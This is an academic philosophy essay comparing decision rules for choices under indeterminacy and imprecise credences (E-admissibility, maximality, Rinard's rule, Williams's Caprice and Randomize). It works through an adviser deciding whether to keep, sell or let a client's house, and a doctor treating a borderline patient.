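The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen have explored sets of credences as a response to thin evidence. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes their example, a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation whose long-term effects nobody can trace. A donor could still act on a best estimate of its total value. Greaves allows that this may be the right response, but Mogensen thinks it is naive, because no single probability or value can reasonably summarize such profound uncertainty.

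The donation will have some definite effect over the next thousand years, but there seems to be no fact about how confident the evidence should make anyone about what that effect will be. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) calls the range of expected values in such cases "irreducible indeterminacy", because neither the evidence nor the principles for weighing it determine one value. On his account, the range does not represent uncertainty about a true figure that more thought would reveal.

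Mara's adviser is in the opposite position. The evidence is complete, but the fact that the credence is supposed to be about is missing. Williams constructs a credal set for this kind of case by working out, for each sharpening, what credence a person with this evidence should have if that sharpening were correct, and putting the result in the set. In Mara's case the right credence in the value reading is 1 on one sharpening and 0 on the other, so the set contains only those two numbers.

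New evidence can narrow a set of credences only if the adviser has something left to learn. Suppose an adviser who has just met Mara has credences from 0.3 to 0.5. Letting the house is better than keeping it at every credence in that range, since keeping is worth at most 5, but selling is better than letting at credences below 0.4. A few long conversations might narrow the range to between 0.3 and 0.35, and selling would then be best at every credence in it. No conversation can narrow the set containing 0 and 1, because the adviser who has that set already knows everything.

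Lewis's *Should you go with your best guess?* offers another way to think about thin evidence, on which a credence can be precise but fragile, meaning that further thought or information would easily move it. The essay warns against confusing this fragility with indeterminate belief, which involves suspending judgement. The warning matters even more for Mara's adviser, because no further information should move a credence about Mara's reluctance, so that credence could not be fragile in this sense.

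### Filling the gap between 0 and 1

A credal set is *closed under mixing*, or convex, if it contains every weighted average of its members. A convex set that contains 0.3 and 0.5 also contains every value between them. Levi requires credal sets to be convex.

The closure requirement makes sense when evidence is thin. Considerations for and against a claim can vary in weight, so if the evidence excludes neither 0.3 nor 0.5, it is hard to see how it could exclude 0.4. Williams notes, however, that Richard Jeffrey, who also used credal sets for ordinary uncertainty, rejected closure.

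Without Levi's closure requirement, a set of credences can lead to forbidding the rescuer in the flooded mine from doing nothing, which would save 90 of the 100 miners for sure. Suppose the rescuer has no idea which shaft the miners are in, and someone represents this by a set containing only credences 0 and 1 that they are in a given shaft. An option is *E-admissible* if at least one credence in the set makes it best. Each of these two credences makes it best to block one of the shafts, so a rule that permitted only E-admissible options would forbid doing nothing. The closure requirement adds all the credences in between. Doing nothing is best at credences from 0.1 to 0.9, so the rule then permits it. In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams credits the requirement with saving Levi's theory from forbidding this option.

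The reason for closure doesn't apply to Mara's adviser. A credence of 0.5 would belong in the set only if it were right on some sharpening, and it is right on neither. Williams says that insisting on closure here would be "utterly ad hoc". This seems correct as long as the set consists of the credences that the sharpenings support. An adviser who thought that Mara's reluctance was partly a value might have a reason to include 0.5, but would then have a reason to use it alone.

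A credal set can represent both an adviser who has almost no evidence about an ordinary fact and one who knows that there is no fact, but the reason for using a set determines what goes into it. The first adviser's set contains every credence from 0 to 1, and the second's contains only 0 and 1.

### What each rule tells the adviser

If different credences favour different options, maximizing expected value no longer picks one out. There are several rules that could replace it:

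- *E-admissibility* permits an option if at least one credence in the set makes it best.
- *Maximality* permits an option unless some other option is better at every credence in the set.
- *Worst-case choice* selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
- *Minimax regret* works out how far each option can fall short of the best one, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

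The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* tentatively traces maximality to Amartya Sen's 1970 work. Levi's own rule, as Williams summarizes it, first discards every option that isn't E-admissible and then applies worst-case choice to the rest.

With letting worth 6 on both readings, as in Mara's original table, the rules give these verdicts.

| Rule | Only 0 and 1 | Every credence from 0 to 1 |
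|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Keep or sell | Keep, sell or let |
| Maximality | Keep, sell or let | Keep, sell or let |
| Worst-case choice | Let | Let |
| Minimax regret | Let | Let |
| Levi's two steps | Keep or sell | Let |

Keeping is best at a credence of 1, and selling is best at a credence of 0. Letting is best only at credences from 0.4 to 0.6, so E-admissibility permits it only if the set includes at least one credence in that range.

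Maximality permits letting on both sets because neither keeping nor selling is better than letting at every credence in the set. Keeping is worse at 0, and selling is worse at 1. Adding the credences between 0 and 1 can't change this result, because the difference in expected value between any two options is linear in p, so an option that is better at both ends is better everywhere in between.

The worst cases are 0 for keeping, 0 for selling and 6 for letting. The largest shortfalls are 10, 10 and 4. Both rules therefore select letting, whichever set the adviser uses.

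Under Levi's two-step rule, the result depends on whether the set of credences includes the whole interval or only its endpoints. With the whole interval, all three options survive the first step, and letting wins the second because it has the best worst case. With only the endpoints, the first step eliminates letting, and the second leaves keeping and selling tied.

Williams suggests treating Levi's second step as a separate kind of criticism. Perhaps a permissible option can still be reckless, and choosing by the worst case is how to avoid recklessness. On the endpoint set, though, Mara's adviser could not avoid this criticism, because letting is not permissible and keeping and selling both risk a result of 0. "Risk" may be the wrong word here, since there is nothing to find out.

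The rules also differ in the information they need. The hedging policy assumed that 10 on the value reading counts for as much as 10 on the bias reading. E-admissibility and maximality don't need that assumption on either of these two sets, because doubling one column of the table, or adding the same amount to every entry in it, doesn't change which options they allow. Worst-case choice and minimax regret do depend on how the columns compare. If the value column counts for three times as much, letting falls short by 12 on the value reading, while keeping never falls short by more than 10, so minimax regret selects keeping. If Mara is 20 units better off on the bias reading whatever happens to the house, the worst cases become 10, 0 and 6, and worst-case choice also selects keeping. An adviser who can't say how a value and a bias compare in importance therefore can't rely on worst-case choice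 or minimax regret, the two rules that are sure to pick an option.

The small-improvement test involves a similar trade-off. When no tenants are available, E-admissibility and maximality permit either keeping or selling the house, whether the neighbour's offer is worth 0.1 or 9. Worst-case choice and minimax regret require the adviser to keep the house even if the offer is worth only 0.1.

### A worse tenant and a coin

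Suppose the only tenant offers so little rent that letting is worth 4 on both readings. At any credence, either keeping or selling is worth at least 5, so letting is never best, and E-admissibility forbids it on both sets. Maximality still permits it, because letting beats keeping at credence 0 and selling at credence 1. Worst-case choice and minimax regret require it.

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) discusses a more extreme example of the same structure. One option saves 100 lives if a certain claim is true, a second saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Your credences in the claim run from below 0.01 to above 0.99. Maximality permits you to choose the third option, even though, at every credence, one of the other options saves at least 50 lives in expectation. Thornley thinks choosing the third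 option would be morally wrong.

He then adds a fair coin. If you take the first option on heads and the second on tails, you save 50 lives in expectation at every credence, so maximality no longer permits you to save only one. Mara's adviser can do the same by keeping the house on heads and selling it on tails. Whichever reading is correct, this plan has an even chance of yielding 10 or 0, so its expected value is 5. Letting the house, which is worth 4, is therefore no longer permissible.

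Thornley quotes Howard Raiffa's 1961 version of the point. If you don't know what mix of red and black balls an urn contains, you can't say how likely you are to guess the colour of the next ball drawn correctly. But if you choose your guess by flipping a coin, you have a known 50% probability of being right. Mara's adviser had no known probability to justify averaging 10 and 0, and the coin provides one.

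| Rule, with letting worth 4 | Without a coin | With a coin |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility, only 0 and 1 | Keep or sell | Keep or sell |
| E-admissibility, every credence from 0 to 1 | Keep or sell | Keep, sell or flip |
| Maximality, either set | Keep, sell or let | Keep, sell or flip |
| Worst-case choice, either set | Let | Flip |
| Minimax regret, either set | Let | Flip |

The coin illustrates a general result that Thornley takes from a 1984 paper by David Pearce. If an option isn't best at any credence in the set, some lottery over the other options is better than it at every credence in the set. This gives people who accept maximality a reason to avoid options that aren't E-admissible, as long as they can randomize.

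In a footnote, Thornley adds that the result requires a closed, convex set. Mara's original table shows why. When letting is worth 6, it isn't best at a credence of 0 or 1. If the adviser instead keeps the house with chance q and sells it otherwise, the lottery is worth 10q on the value reading and 10(1 − q) on the bias reading, and at least one of these is 5 or less. So no other option or lottery is better than letting on both readings, yet E-admissibility forbids letting if the set contains only 0 and 1. A defender of that verdict needs an argument that doesn't depend on lotteries.

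When letting is worth between 5 and 10, E-admissibility permits it or not depending only on closure, while maximality permits it with or without closure. Below 5, closure makes no difference, and the verdict depends on the rule and on whether the adviser may randomize. At exactly 5, letting ties with keeping and selling at even odds, and no lottery is better.

In the discussion of Thornley's essay, Jesse Clifton objects to requiring someone to prefer a coin flip between two options to a third option when they prefer neither of the two to the third. Suppose Mara's adviser prefers flipping to letting at 4, and the coin lands heads. The adviser is now supposed to keep the house, but maximality gives no preference for keeping it over letting it. The same problem would have arisen with tails, and the adviser could foresee this before the toss. Inconsistencies of this sort can also cause losses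 over a series of choices. Clifton calls the inconsistency an unfortunate feature of maximality but offers no fix.

Thornley replies that such a preference can be reasonable. If you can help either Amy or Bobby, you might think it fairer to toss a coin than to choose between them. That reason doesn't apply to the house, because only Mara's interests are at stake. He also admits that the principle has an even stranger consequence, which also arises in Mara's case. Suppose a second tenant would make letting worth 3.9, slightly less than the first. A lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the second tenant, a 10 per cent chance of keeping and a 10 per cent chance of selling is worth 4.12 on both readings. The adviser must prefer this lottery to the first tenant, even though it will most likely result in the worse tenant.

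Another commenter argues that an option becomes impermissible only when the person has thought of the better lottery. Thornley objects that if we remembered that a third option beats the one we are considering, but forgot what it was, going ahead would still seem wrong. This disagreement may matter for complicated lotteries, but it doesn't affect Mara's case, because her adviser can easily think of flipping a coin.

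E-admissibility on the endpoint set also has an odd consequence. It permits either keeping or selling but forbids tossing a coin to decide between them, because on each sharpening the toss is worth 5 and another option is worth 10. Williams accepts that deciding by a coin may be impermissible in such cases.

### Whether credal sets can guide action

Maximality permits all three of the adviser's original options, which raises the question of whether credal sets give any guidance. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with limited resources, debated a much larger version of this question in 2026. DiGiovanni argues that impartial altruism justifies preferring one action to another only if we have reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves would give the preferred action the higher expected value. He thinks we always understand consequences across the whole future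 too coarsely to have such a reason, and concludes that impartial altruism never justifies such a preference.

DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people who have no idea what their actions will do in the long run, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. He answers the objection that we have to choose something anyway by saying that being forced to choose doesn't give us an altruistic reason for either option. Mara's adviser could similarly separate reasons based on her welfare from other reasons. If her welfare doesn't settle what to do with the house, the adviser might follow her instructions, or refuse to sell a family home without her clear consent, though such reasons don't make the chosen option better for her.

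Thornley's essay, which won first prize in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, proposes choosing an action that is uniquely best at some credence in the set. No other action, mixed or not, can then be better at every credence. He thinks people can find such an action by maximizing expected value with the credence they would give if forced to name one, and he concludes that this takes them almost back to where they began. After a commenter objected that picking one permissible credence is very different from having it, he conceded that his conclusion may have been an overstatement.

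The rule may also be hard to apply. To show that it excludes something, Thornley considers giving $5 to a particular charity. He first argued that reflection could hardly make $5 better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so some lottery must be better than giving exactly $5. A commenter pointed out that the three gifts could be equally good, and Thornley agreed that the test fails. The question is then whether reflection could make the $5 gift at least joint best among all available actions, which he admits is much harder to answer. Mara's adviser can check this directly because her table has only three options.

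The judges' comments in Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026) include the more basic doubt that being best at one credence is very weak support for an action, because the same action may be terrible at another. One judge was reluctant to let such support override other plausible moral views. The doubt applies well to Mara's endpoint set, where keeping and selling are each best at one credence and worth 0 at the other. Letting does fairly well at both, but it is the only option that E-admissibility forbids.

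In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects to maximality because a single credence can block a preference that all the others support. He prefers a graded measure. In one version, the degree to which one option is better than another is the midpoint of its range of expected values minus the midpoint of the other's, divided by the sum of half the width of each range. Suppose keeping ranges from 0 to 10, so its midpoint and half its width are both 5, and letting is always worth 6. Letting is then better than keeping to degree (6 − 5)/(5 + 0), or 0.2. If letting is worth only 4, the degree is −0.2.

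These comparisons agree with the hedging policy at even odds because, with two readings, the midpoint of an option's range is the average of its two values, which is also its expected value at a credence of 0.5. For Mara's adviser, the graded measure therefore brings back the single credence that the credal set was meant to replace.

Clifton's main objection to the midpoint rule is that adding the same background consequences to two options can reverse their order. Vinding gives an example with four extreme credences, at which option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, and option B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. Their midpoints are 0 and −1. Adding −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options makes A worth 0, −2, 0 and 0, and B worth −1, −1, 1 and −1, so the midpoints become −1 and 0. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because the comparison is about the total outcomes we expect, and the same background can affect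 the two options' ranges differently. In Mara's case, each midpoint is the average of two numbers, so adding the same background to both options changes their midpoints equally and can't reverse their order.

Vinding also defends grading because the edges of a credal set are vague. If plausible credences shade gradually into implausible ones, it seems wrong for a decision to depend on whether a credence at the edge is just inside or just outside the set. A commenter replies that the set lists only the ways of completing a person's incomplete information, so no member is more of an outlier than another. Vinding's argument is persuasive when evidence is thin, since it is hard to say why a range should stop at 0.75 and not 0.76. It is much weaker for the endpoint set, because 0 and 1 come directly from the two sharpenings and neither is a fringe opinion at the edge of a range.

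Aldred and Tremlett report that the winning essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. Most of the dispute is about people who know too little, so even a complete answer to DiGiovanni would not show what to do when someone knows everything and the question still has no answer.

### Beliefs that are themselves indeterminate

An adviser whose credal set contains 0 and 1 may still have a definite state of belief, which the set describes. Cian Dorr and Michael Caie have instead defended the view that a person's belief about an indeterminate question should itself be indeterminate. Since there is no fact about whether Mara's reluctance is a value, on their view there should be no fact about whether her adviser believes that it is.

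Credal sets can also represent this kind of belief. According to Bowen, Susanna Rinard interprets each member of the set as a permissible way of making the person's attitude precise. A description of the person is determinately true if it fits every member. On the endpoint set, it is determinately true that the adviser is certain of one of the two readings, but indeterminate which one. The adviser's credence is determinately not 0.5. If the set were the whole interval, it would be indeterminate whether the adviser was certain of either reading, so closure also affects which state of mind the set describes.

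Bowen takes another interpretation of the same set from Mark Kaplan. On this interpretation, the set records only comparisons, such as whether a person is more confident in one claim than another. It is then a definite fact that an adviser with the endpoint set is neither more nor less confident in the value reading than in the bias reading, nor equally confident in both.

Bowen uses both interpretations. A set of credences represents a determinate attitude, following Kaplan, and a *set of sets* represents an indeterminate attitude, following Rinard. This distinguishes two advisers who would otherwise look the same. One has a single set containing both 0 and 1, and definitely makes no comparison between the readings. The other has two sets, one containing only 0 and the other only 1, and it is indeterminate which reading this adviser is certain of.

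The difference can affect what happens to the house. Suppose each adviser applies maximality within each set. The first adviser's only set permits letting at 6. The second adviser has one set containing only credence 1, which requires keeping, and another containing only credence 0, which requires selling, so both forbid letting. Bowen allows people to adopt either attitude to an indeterminate claim, so an adviser may be free to choose the one that permits letting.

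In 2014, Williams wrote that people he talked to often connected credal sets with indeterminate belief, but that he knew of no detailed published examination of the connection. He had already criticized the idea of indeterminate belief in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, which responds to David Barnett's argument for it. Barnett argues that we should clearly obey the rule "if it seems to you that p, believe that p". In a borderline case it is unclear whether it seems to us that p, so we can clearly obey the rule only if it is equally unclear whether we believe p.

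Williams's first doubt is that it is hard to know what an indeterminate belief would be like, or what behaviour would be typical of it. An adviser who believes that Mara's reluctance is a value will defend it to her sister, while one who believes it is a bias will call the buyer back. It isn't obvious what an adviser would do if it were indeterminate which of these they believed.

Williams also asks how anyone could have the right indeterminate belief. The adviser would have to believe the value reading on exactly those sharpenings where it is true, so something in the adviser's head would have to vary with the status of Mara's reluctance. One possible answer uses a view Williams mentions elsewhere, that what people believe is always precise and only our descriptions of their beliefs are vague. On this view, the adviser believes many precise things about Mara's history. On one sharpening,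 "her reluctance is a value" expresses one of those things, and on the other it expresses something the adviser rejects. The adviser then needs no special effort to match belief to truth, because the same vague word, "value", makes it indeterminate both whether her reluctance is a value and whether the adviser believes it is.

This doesn't answer Williams's doubts about action. If it is indeterminate whether the adviser believes the value reading, and beliefs lead to action in the usual way, then it should be indeterminate whether the adviser keeps the house. But nobody can indeterminately keep a house. Renting it out doesn't count as doing so, because an adviser who signs a lease has definitely done something that neither belief would recommend. Whatever the adviser does, they should be willing to judge that they acted rationally. But that judgement is indeterminate, and on Barnett's view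 the adviser would be wrong to make it outright.

Williams thinks Barnett has put the indeterminacy in the wrong place. The ordinary rule about believing truths determinately applies, but it is indeterminate what the rule requires of Mara's adviser. The adviser is therefore not determinately required to have an indeterminate belief, and someone who is definitely certain of either reading believes as they should on one of the two sharpenings.

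## Choice rules based on supervaluation

If it is indeterminate what Mara's adviser ought to believe, the adviser could leave beliefs aside and apply supervaluation directly to the options. The adviser would then assert only the claims about the options that hold on both sharpenings.

| Claim | If the drive is a value | If the drive is a bias | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping is best | True | False | Indeterminate |
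| Selling is best | False | True | Indeterminate |
| Letting is best | False | False | Determinately false |
| Either keeping or selling is best | True | True | Determinately true |
| Letting is better than keeping | False | True | Indeterminate |
| Letting is within 4 units of the best option | True | True | Determinately true |

So the adviser can be sure both that letting the house is not the best option and that it comes within 4 units of the best. The main rules that philosophers have based on supervaluation use only the fact that letting is not best, so they forbid it.

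### Rinard's rule

Rinard (2015), in *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities*, applies supervaluation to which actions are permissible. Adam Elga had argued that people who represent a state of belief with a set of probability functions can't supply a plausible theory of choice. Rinard responds by treating the functions in the set as sharpenings. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible according to every function, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible according to every function. If the functions disagree, its permissibility is indeterminate.

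If the adviser's set contains only the credences 0 and 1, it is indeterminate whether keeping or selling the house is permissible. Letting the house is determinately impermissible. If the set contains every credence from 0 to 1, letting the house is permissible at credences from 0.4 to 0.6, so its permissibility is indeterminate too.

Rinard argues that everyone in the debate had wrongly assumed that an acceptable theory must classify each action as either permissible or impermissible. The comparison with vague words supports her, since nobody thinks a theory of colour has failed if it leaves open whether a borderline tile is red. Many other words have borderline cases, and it is hard to see why "permissible" should not. *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* applies the same method to the word "credence", as an alternative to using sets of probabilities. An adviser who treated "credence" this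 way would still find it indeterminate whether keeping or selling has the higher expected value.

But the adviser has to do something with the house, whereas people can usually leave a tile unclassified. Williams complains that Rinard's rule, applied to a case like this, implies only that it is indeterminate how to act, which was already the adviser's problem. He thinks the rule even makes the problem worse, because it also covers people who merely lack evidence, and so makes it indeterminate what they should do too.

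The rule could still be correct, since a correct account of what is permissible might not help someone who has to choose. It also offers some help, because it firmly excludes letting the house. But that is its only firm guidance, which is awkward because many people in the adviser's position would find letting the most attractive option.

### The Cabinet and Caprice

Williams developed a rule that does permit something. His example uses the Cabinet, the machine that makes it indeterminate whether Alpha, who goes in, is Omega, who comes out. Alpha can invest money for Omega's benefit or spend it on a party. Williams gives Alpha's life up to that point a value of −100, the years after it 100, the riches from the investment 100 and the party 10. Alpha gets the later years and any riches only if he is Omega.

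| Option | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega | Expected value at even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 | −40 |

The last column applies only to the version of the machine that works by chance. In that version, investing is better whenever the chance of survival is above 0.1.

To work out what a rule should recommend in the indeterminate version, Williams imagines making the offer to many duplicates of Alpha and varying the prize. They might all invest however small the prize, all reject however large it is, or all switch at some threshold. Or they might act *inconstantly*, with some investing and others rejecting for the same prize.

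Williams's case for the inconstant pattern assumes that what matters to Alpha is whether he himself survives, so he should care about Omega's riches if and only if he is Omega. Duplicates who always reject the offer give Omega's interests no weight, as if Omega were definitely someone else, and those who always invest act as if Omega were definitely themselves, although the question has no definite answer. Williams argues that the threshold pattern fits best with a hidden fact about survival or with degrees of truth. For someone who rejects both views, only the inconstant pattern remains.

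Williams offers this as a reason to explore the inconstant pattern, not as proof that it is right. An adviser who believes Mara's reluctance is partly a value can reasonably stop at the threshold pattern and keep the hedging policy.

The rule that allows inconstancy is *Caprice*, a name Williams takes from Brian Weatherson's manuscript *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. Weatherson argues there that all earlier attempts to extend orthodox decision theory to indeterminate degrees of belief were incoherent, and proposes a more modest alternative. In the form that Williams starts with, Caprice makes an option permissible if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. Alpha may therefore invest or reject, although an expected-value maximiser at even chances would have to invest. Mara's adviser may keep the house or sell it. (These are also the options that are E-admissible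 if the adviser's credal set contains only 0 and 1.)

Caprice forbids letting, because letting is best on neither sharpening. "Best" here means highest in expected value, given everything the person believes on that sharpening. Caprice therefore permits the rescuer in the flooded mine to do nothing, which is the right choice even though it is certain not to turn out best. Nothing about the mine is indeterminate, so the rescuer has a credence of 0.5 on every sharpening, and doing nothing has the highest expected value at that credence. Mara's adviser, by contrast, is certain of the value reading on one sharpening and of the bias reading on the other, and letting is second best on both.

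So the prohibition depends on the claim that no sharpening supports a middling credence. Someone who accepts Caprice but thinks the adviser's credence of 0.5 is correct on some sharpening should permit letting.

### Chances of choosing

Caprice permits inconstancy but doesn't require it. A pessimistic Alpha could always choose the option with the better worst case and so reject the offer, since −90 is better than −100. An optimist could always invest, in the hope of 100. Someone following Caprice could also switch at a threshold, choosing to act on the survival sharpening only when the prize is large.

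To exclude such patterns, Williams adds a second rule, *Randomize*. If an option is best on a fraction k of the sharpenings, the person should choose it with probability k. Mara's drive has two sharpenings, so the adviser should keep the house with probability 0.5 and sell it with probability 0.5. If there were three admissible standards for a value and her reluctance met two of them, the probability of keeping the house would be 2/3. When there are infinitely many sharpenings, the rule requires weights on them, which are as hard to justify as they were for degrees of truth.

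The 0.5 in Randomize is the chance that the adviser will end up keeping the house. It describes how the adviser is disposed to choose and, unlike the hedging policy's 0.5, isn't a credence about Mara. On each sharpening, the adviser's credence in the value reading is 1 or 0, and the adviser never multiplies a payoff by 0.5.

The hedging policy and Randomize can respond differently when the payoffs change. Suppose keeping the house is worth 1,000 on the value reading instead of 10. At even odds, keeping now has an expected value of 500 under the hedging policy, so the adviser always keeps the house. Under Randomize, the adviser still sells it half the time, because selling is still best on the bias reading.

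If the two columns don't share a scale, replacing 10 with 1,000 in one of them changes nothing that matters, and the adviser is right to ignore it. If they do share a scale, ignoring so large a difference seems reckless. Under Randomize, the adviser doesn't have to compare values across readings, but also can't use such a comparison when there is one.

Williams distinguishes choosing at random from deciding to toss a coin. If you want two cupcakes equally and can have only one, people will sensibly tell you to just pick one. Their advice is about how to choose, like advice to choose quickly. It doesn't mean you should add a coin toss as a third option and choose that. The toss is worth exactly as much as either cupcake, so adding it would create a three-way tie. This matters for Mara's adviser because Caprice permits keeping and selling but forbids a coin toss between them.

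The best independent support for Randomize comes from how people talk about borderline cases. Williams assumes that saying something true is worth 1 and something false −1. Under Randomize, a person looking at a reddish-orange patch should then call it red with a probability equal to the proportion of sharpenings on which it is red. That seems about right, since people's verdicts on such patches vary, and they say "red" more often for redder ones.

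The rule also helps explain why people deny that there is a sharp boundary between any two neighbouring patches. If there are 100 ways to draw the line, the claim that it falls between two particular neighbours is true on only one of them. A person who follows Randomize will deny that claim 99 times in 100, even though it is determinately true that the line falls somewhere. Someone who believed in a hidden boundary would have very low confidence in each such claim but usually wouldn't call it false. This is an advantage of Williams's rule over theories with hidden boundaries. But very little depends on what a person calls a patch of colour, so the way people classify patches is weak evidence about how to decide what happens to someone's home.

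When applied to houses, the rule has the uncomfortable result that advisers may treat identical clients in opposite ways. If a hundred advisers each have one client exactly like Mara, about fifty of the clients will keep the house and about fifty will sell it.

### The borderline patient

Williams ends his paper with a much higher-stakes case. A patient is on the borderline between life and death, and a doctor has three options. An excellent but expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive. No treatment is best if the patient is dead, because the money could help others. The third option is a mediocre but cheap treatment. Williams gives no figures, but suppose the expensive treatment brings a living patient 100 units of benefit and deprives others of 30, while the cheap one brings 70 and deprives others of 5. Neither treatment benefits a dead patient.

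| Treatment | Alive | Dead | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 70 | −30 | 20 |
| Cheap | 65 | −5 | 30 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the patient is definitely alive or definitely dead and the doctor doesn't know which, the cheap treatment has the highest expected value for any credence between about 0.07 and 0.83 that the patient is alive. Most doctors with these numbers would give it without much hesitation.

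If it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Caprice forbids the cheap treatment, because it isn't best on either sharpening. The doctor must choose arbitrarily between the expensive treatment and none. Williams accepts this result and concludes that "action under indeterminacy does not tolerate compromise".

With these figures, the cheap treatment is at most 5 units short of the best, while the expensive treatment can be 30 short and giving no treatment can be 70 short. Under Caprice, it matters only whether an option comes first, not how far short it falls. The same thing happens in Mara's case if the rent improves. Caprice forbids letting when it is worth 9.9 on both readings but requires it at 10.1, when it is best on both, although the adviser would give up almost nothing by accepting the lower rent.

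A defender of Caprice can ask what the cheap treatment protects the doctor against, since there is no fact to find out. A doctor certain that the patient was alive would not take 30 units of benefit from the patient to save others 25, and on one sharpening that certainty is correct. On the other sharpening, the same is true with the roles reversed.

This shows that the usual reason for caution is missing, but there may be another reason to compromise. If the doctor gives no treatment, it is indeterminate whether they have abandoned a living patient. If they give the cheap treatment, they determinately have not, and they determinately waste very little money. Both of these last facts hold on every sharpening, so someone who reasons by supervaluation may use them, and they seem to matter when a life may be at stake. Caprice leaves them out because it starts from the norm that one should do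 what is best, not because supervaluation excludes them.

### Making up one's mind

Caprice needs a justification, since it permits actions that nobody can say are right. Williams suggests that when it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it is also indeterminate which beliefs and actions rationality requires of Alpha. Alpha can't do something indeterminate between investing and rejecting, so he has to choose one. He can be sure only that an action required on some sharpening is not *determinately* irrational.

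Such an action has what Williams calls *immunity from neutral criticism*. Suppose the adviser keeps Mara's house, and Mara's sister says this was a mistake. The sister's criticism is correct only if Mara's reluctance is a bias, so in making it she takes a side on the question the adviser had to answer without any grounds. A neutral critic could not say that keeping the house was wrong. Williams compares the adviser's position to that of someone who does something the law no longer punishes, but which may or may not be legal.

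Williams points out that people who think indeterminate claims are untrue can't defend themselves in the same way. They reject the claim that keeping the house is permissible, so if they keep it, a critic can use their own view against them without taking a side.

Williams's preferred account of such a choice is *mind-making*. The adviser judges, for no reason, that Mara's reluctance is a value, and this judgement is both a real belief and a standing commitment. If someone asks next month about Mara's attachment to her mother's piano, and that attachment is like her reluctance in every relevant way, the adviser should treat it as a value too. Picking a cupcake involves neither a new belief nor a commitment, because you can pick the other one tomorrow. Williams needs the commitment to deal with puzzles about series of choices, such as one where a broker offers to cancel Alpha's investment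 for half the money back.

In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss makes a related proposal. She argues that the theory of choice for people with imprecise beliefs should mirror the theory for people in moral dilemmas, and develops permissive norms for both. The comparison fits the adviser's experience. But in a moral dilemma, as many philosophers understand it, a person does wrong whichever option they take. On each of Mara's sharpenings one option is simply right, so it is not determinately true that the adviser is bound to do wrong.

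Williams admits that mind-making is controversial and doesn't want the rest of his theory to depend on it. The adviser forms a belief about the question despite knowing all the facts and knowing that they don't settle it, which people usually consider irrational. Williams replies that because it is indeterminate whether the belief is accurate, a neutral critic can't call it false, and it is also indeterminate whether the adviser should have formed it.

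But the critic can still say that the adviser had no grounds for it, which is true on both sharpenings. The immunity covers what the adviser did, but not how the adviser came to do it. Whether an adviser may make such a judgement on Mara's behalf is a separate question.

### Angst and the pull of the middle option

In a paper on angst and conflicting values, Williams offers an explanation of why these choices are so uncomfortable. Suppose the adviser makes up their mind that Mara's reluctance is a value, and keeps the house. The adviser now believes that selling it would have been wrong. But the judgement was arbitrary and could just as easily have gone the other way, in which case they would have sold it. So by their own standards, the adviser acted well but used an unreliable method.

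Williams treats this unreliability as a defect in the agent, not the action, just as an unreliable machine can still make excellent coffee. A good agent avoids such decisions when possible, and so brings the bower bird the blue spoon rather than the greenish-blue fork. If the alternative to the fork is a red knife, a good agent brings the fork, with some angst, because doing the right thing unreliably is better than being sure to do the wrong thing.

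This could explain why letting Mara's house is so tempting. An adviser who lets it avoids the angst of deciding whether her reluctance is a value. But on Williams's theory, this isn't a good reason to let the house. Under Caprice, letting is determinately impermissible, like bringing the red knife, while keeping and selling are like bringing the fork.

The comparison with the knife isn't very good, though. A red knife doesn't keep the promise even slightly, whereas letting the house gives Mara 6 units out of a possible 10 on either reading. The temptation to let the house also seems to depend on that figure. Many people would do it if letting were worth 9 on both readings, and hardly anyone would if it were worth 1, although the choice between keeping and selling is equally arbitrary in both cases.

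Williams could reply that people will give up something to avoid angst, and that letting sacrifices only 1 unit at 9 but 9 units at 1. To test this, suppose the adviser can hand the decision to a colleague who will either keep the house or sell it. If the adviser only wanted to avoid making the judgement, handing it over should be as attractive as finding a tenant, and would sacrifice less. But it leaves Mara with the same two possible outcomes. An adviser who cares about her would presumably still want to find the tenant. If so, letting is attractive partly because of her welfare, and not only because of the adviser's peace of mind.

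The attraction also resembles *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, because letting is the only option with the same value to Mara on both readings. Ambiguity aversion is one reason for representing beliefs with sets of probabilities. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, argues that it is hard to make sense of ambiguity aversion over a series of choices under any of the rules of Rinard, Moss and Sud, and suggests that an adequate rule has yet to be found.

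### Ways to permit a compromise

Someone who wants to keep supervaluation and still allow Mara to let the house could question whether there are only two sharpenings. Perhaps it is indeterminate *how much* the house matters to her. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, measure this, so that keeping is worth 10w, selling 10(1 − w) and letting 6. If every w is admissible, letting is best on the sharpenings from 0.4 to 0.6, and Caprice permits it. If all values of w have equal weight, an adviser who follows Randomize will let the house one time in five.

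The arithmetic is the same as for a credal set that contains every credence, but the justification is different. Levi's closure requirement adds 0.5 to the set because it lies between two other credences. Here 0.5 is itself a sharpening, on which the house matters moderately to Mara. Intermediate sharpenings like this are plausible for many attachments. They don't help the doctor, because every sharpening counts the patient as either alive or dead, and they don't help an adviser whose question is whether the drive is a value at all.

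Another approach is to apply maximality to the sharpenings. Maximality permits an option if no other option is better on every sharpening. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares it with five other criteria. No option here is better than letting on every sharpening, so maximality permits letting, as it did with credal sets. The doctor may give the cheap treatment for the same reason.

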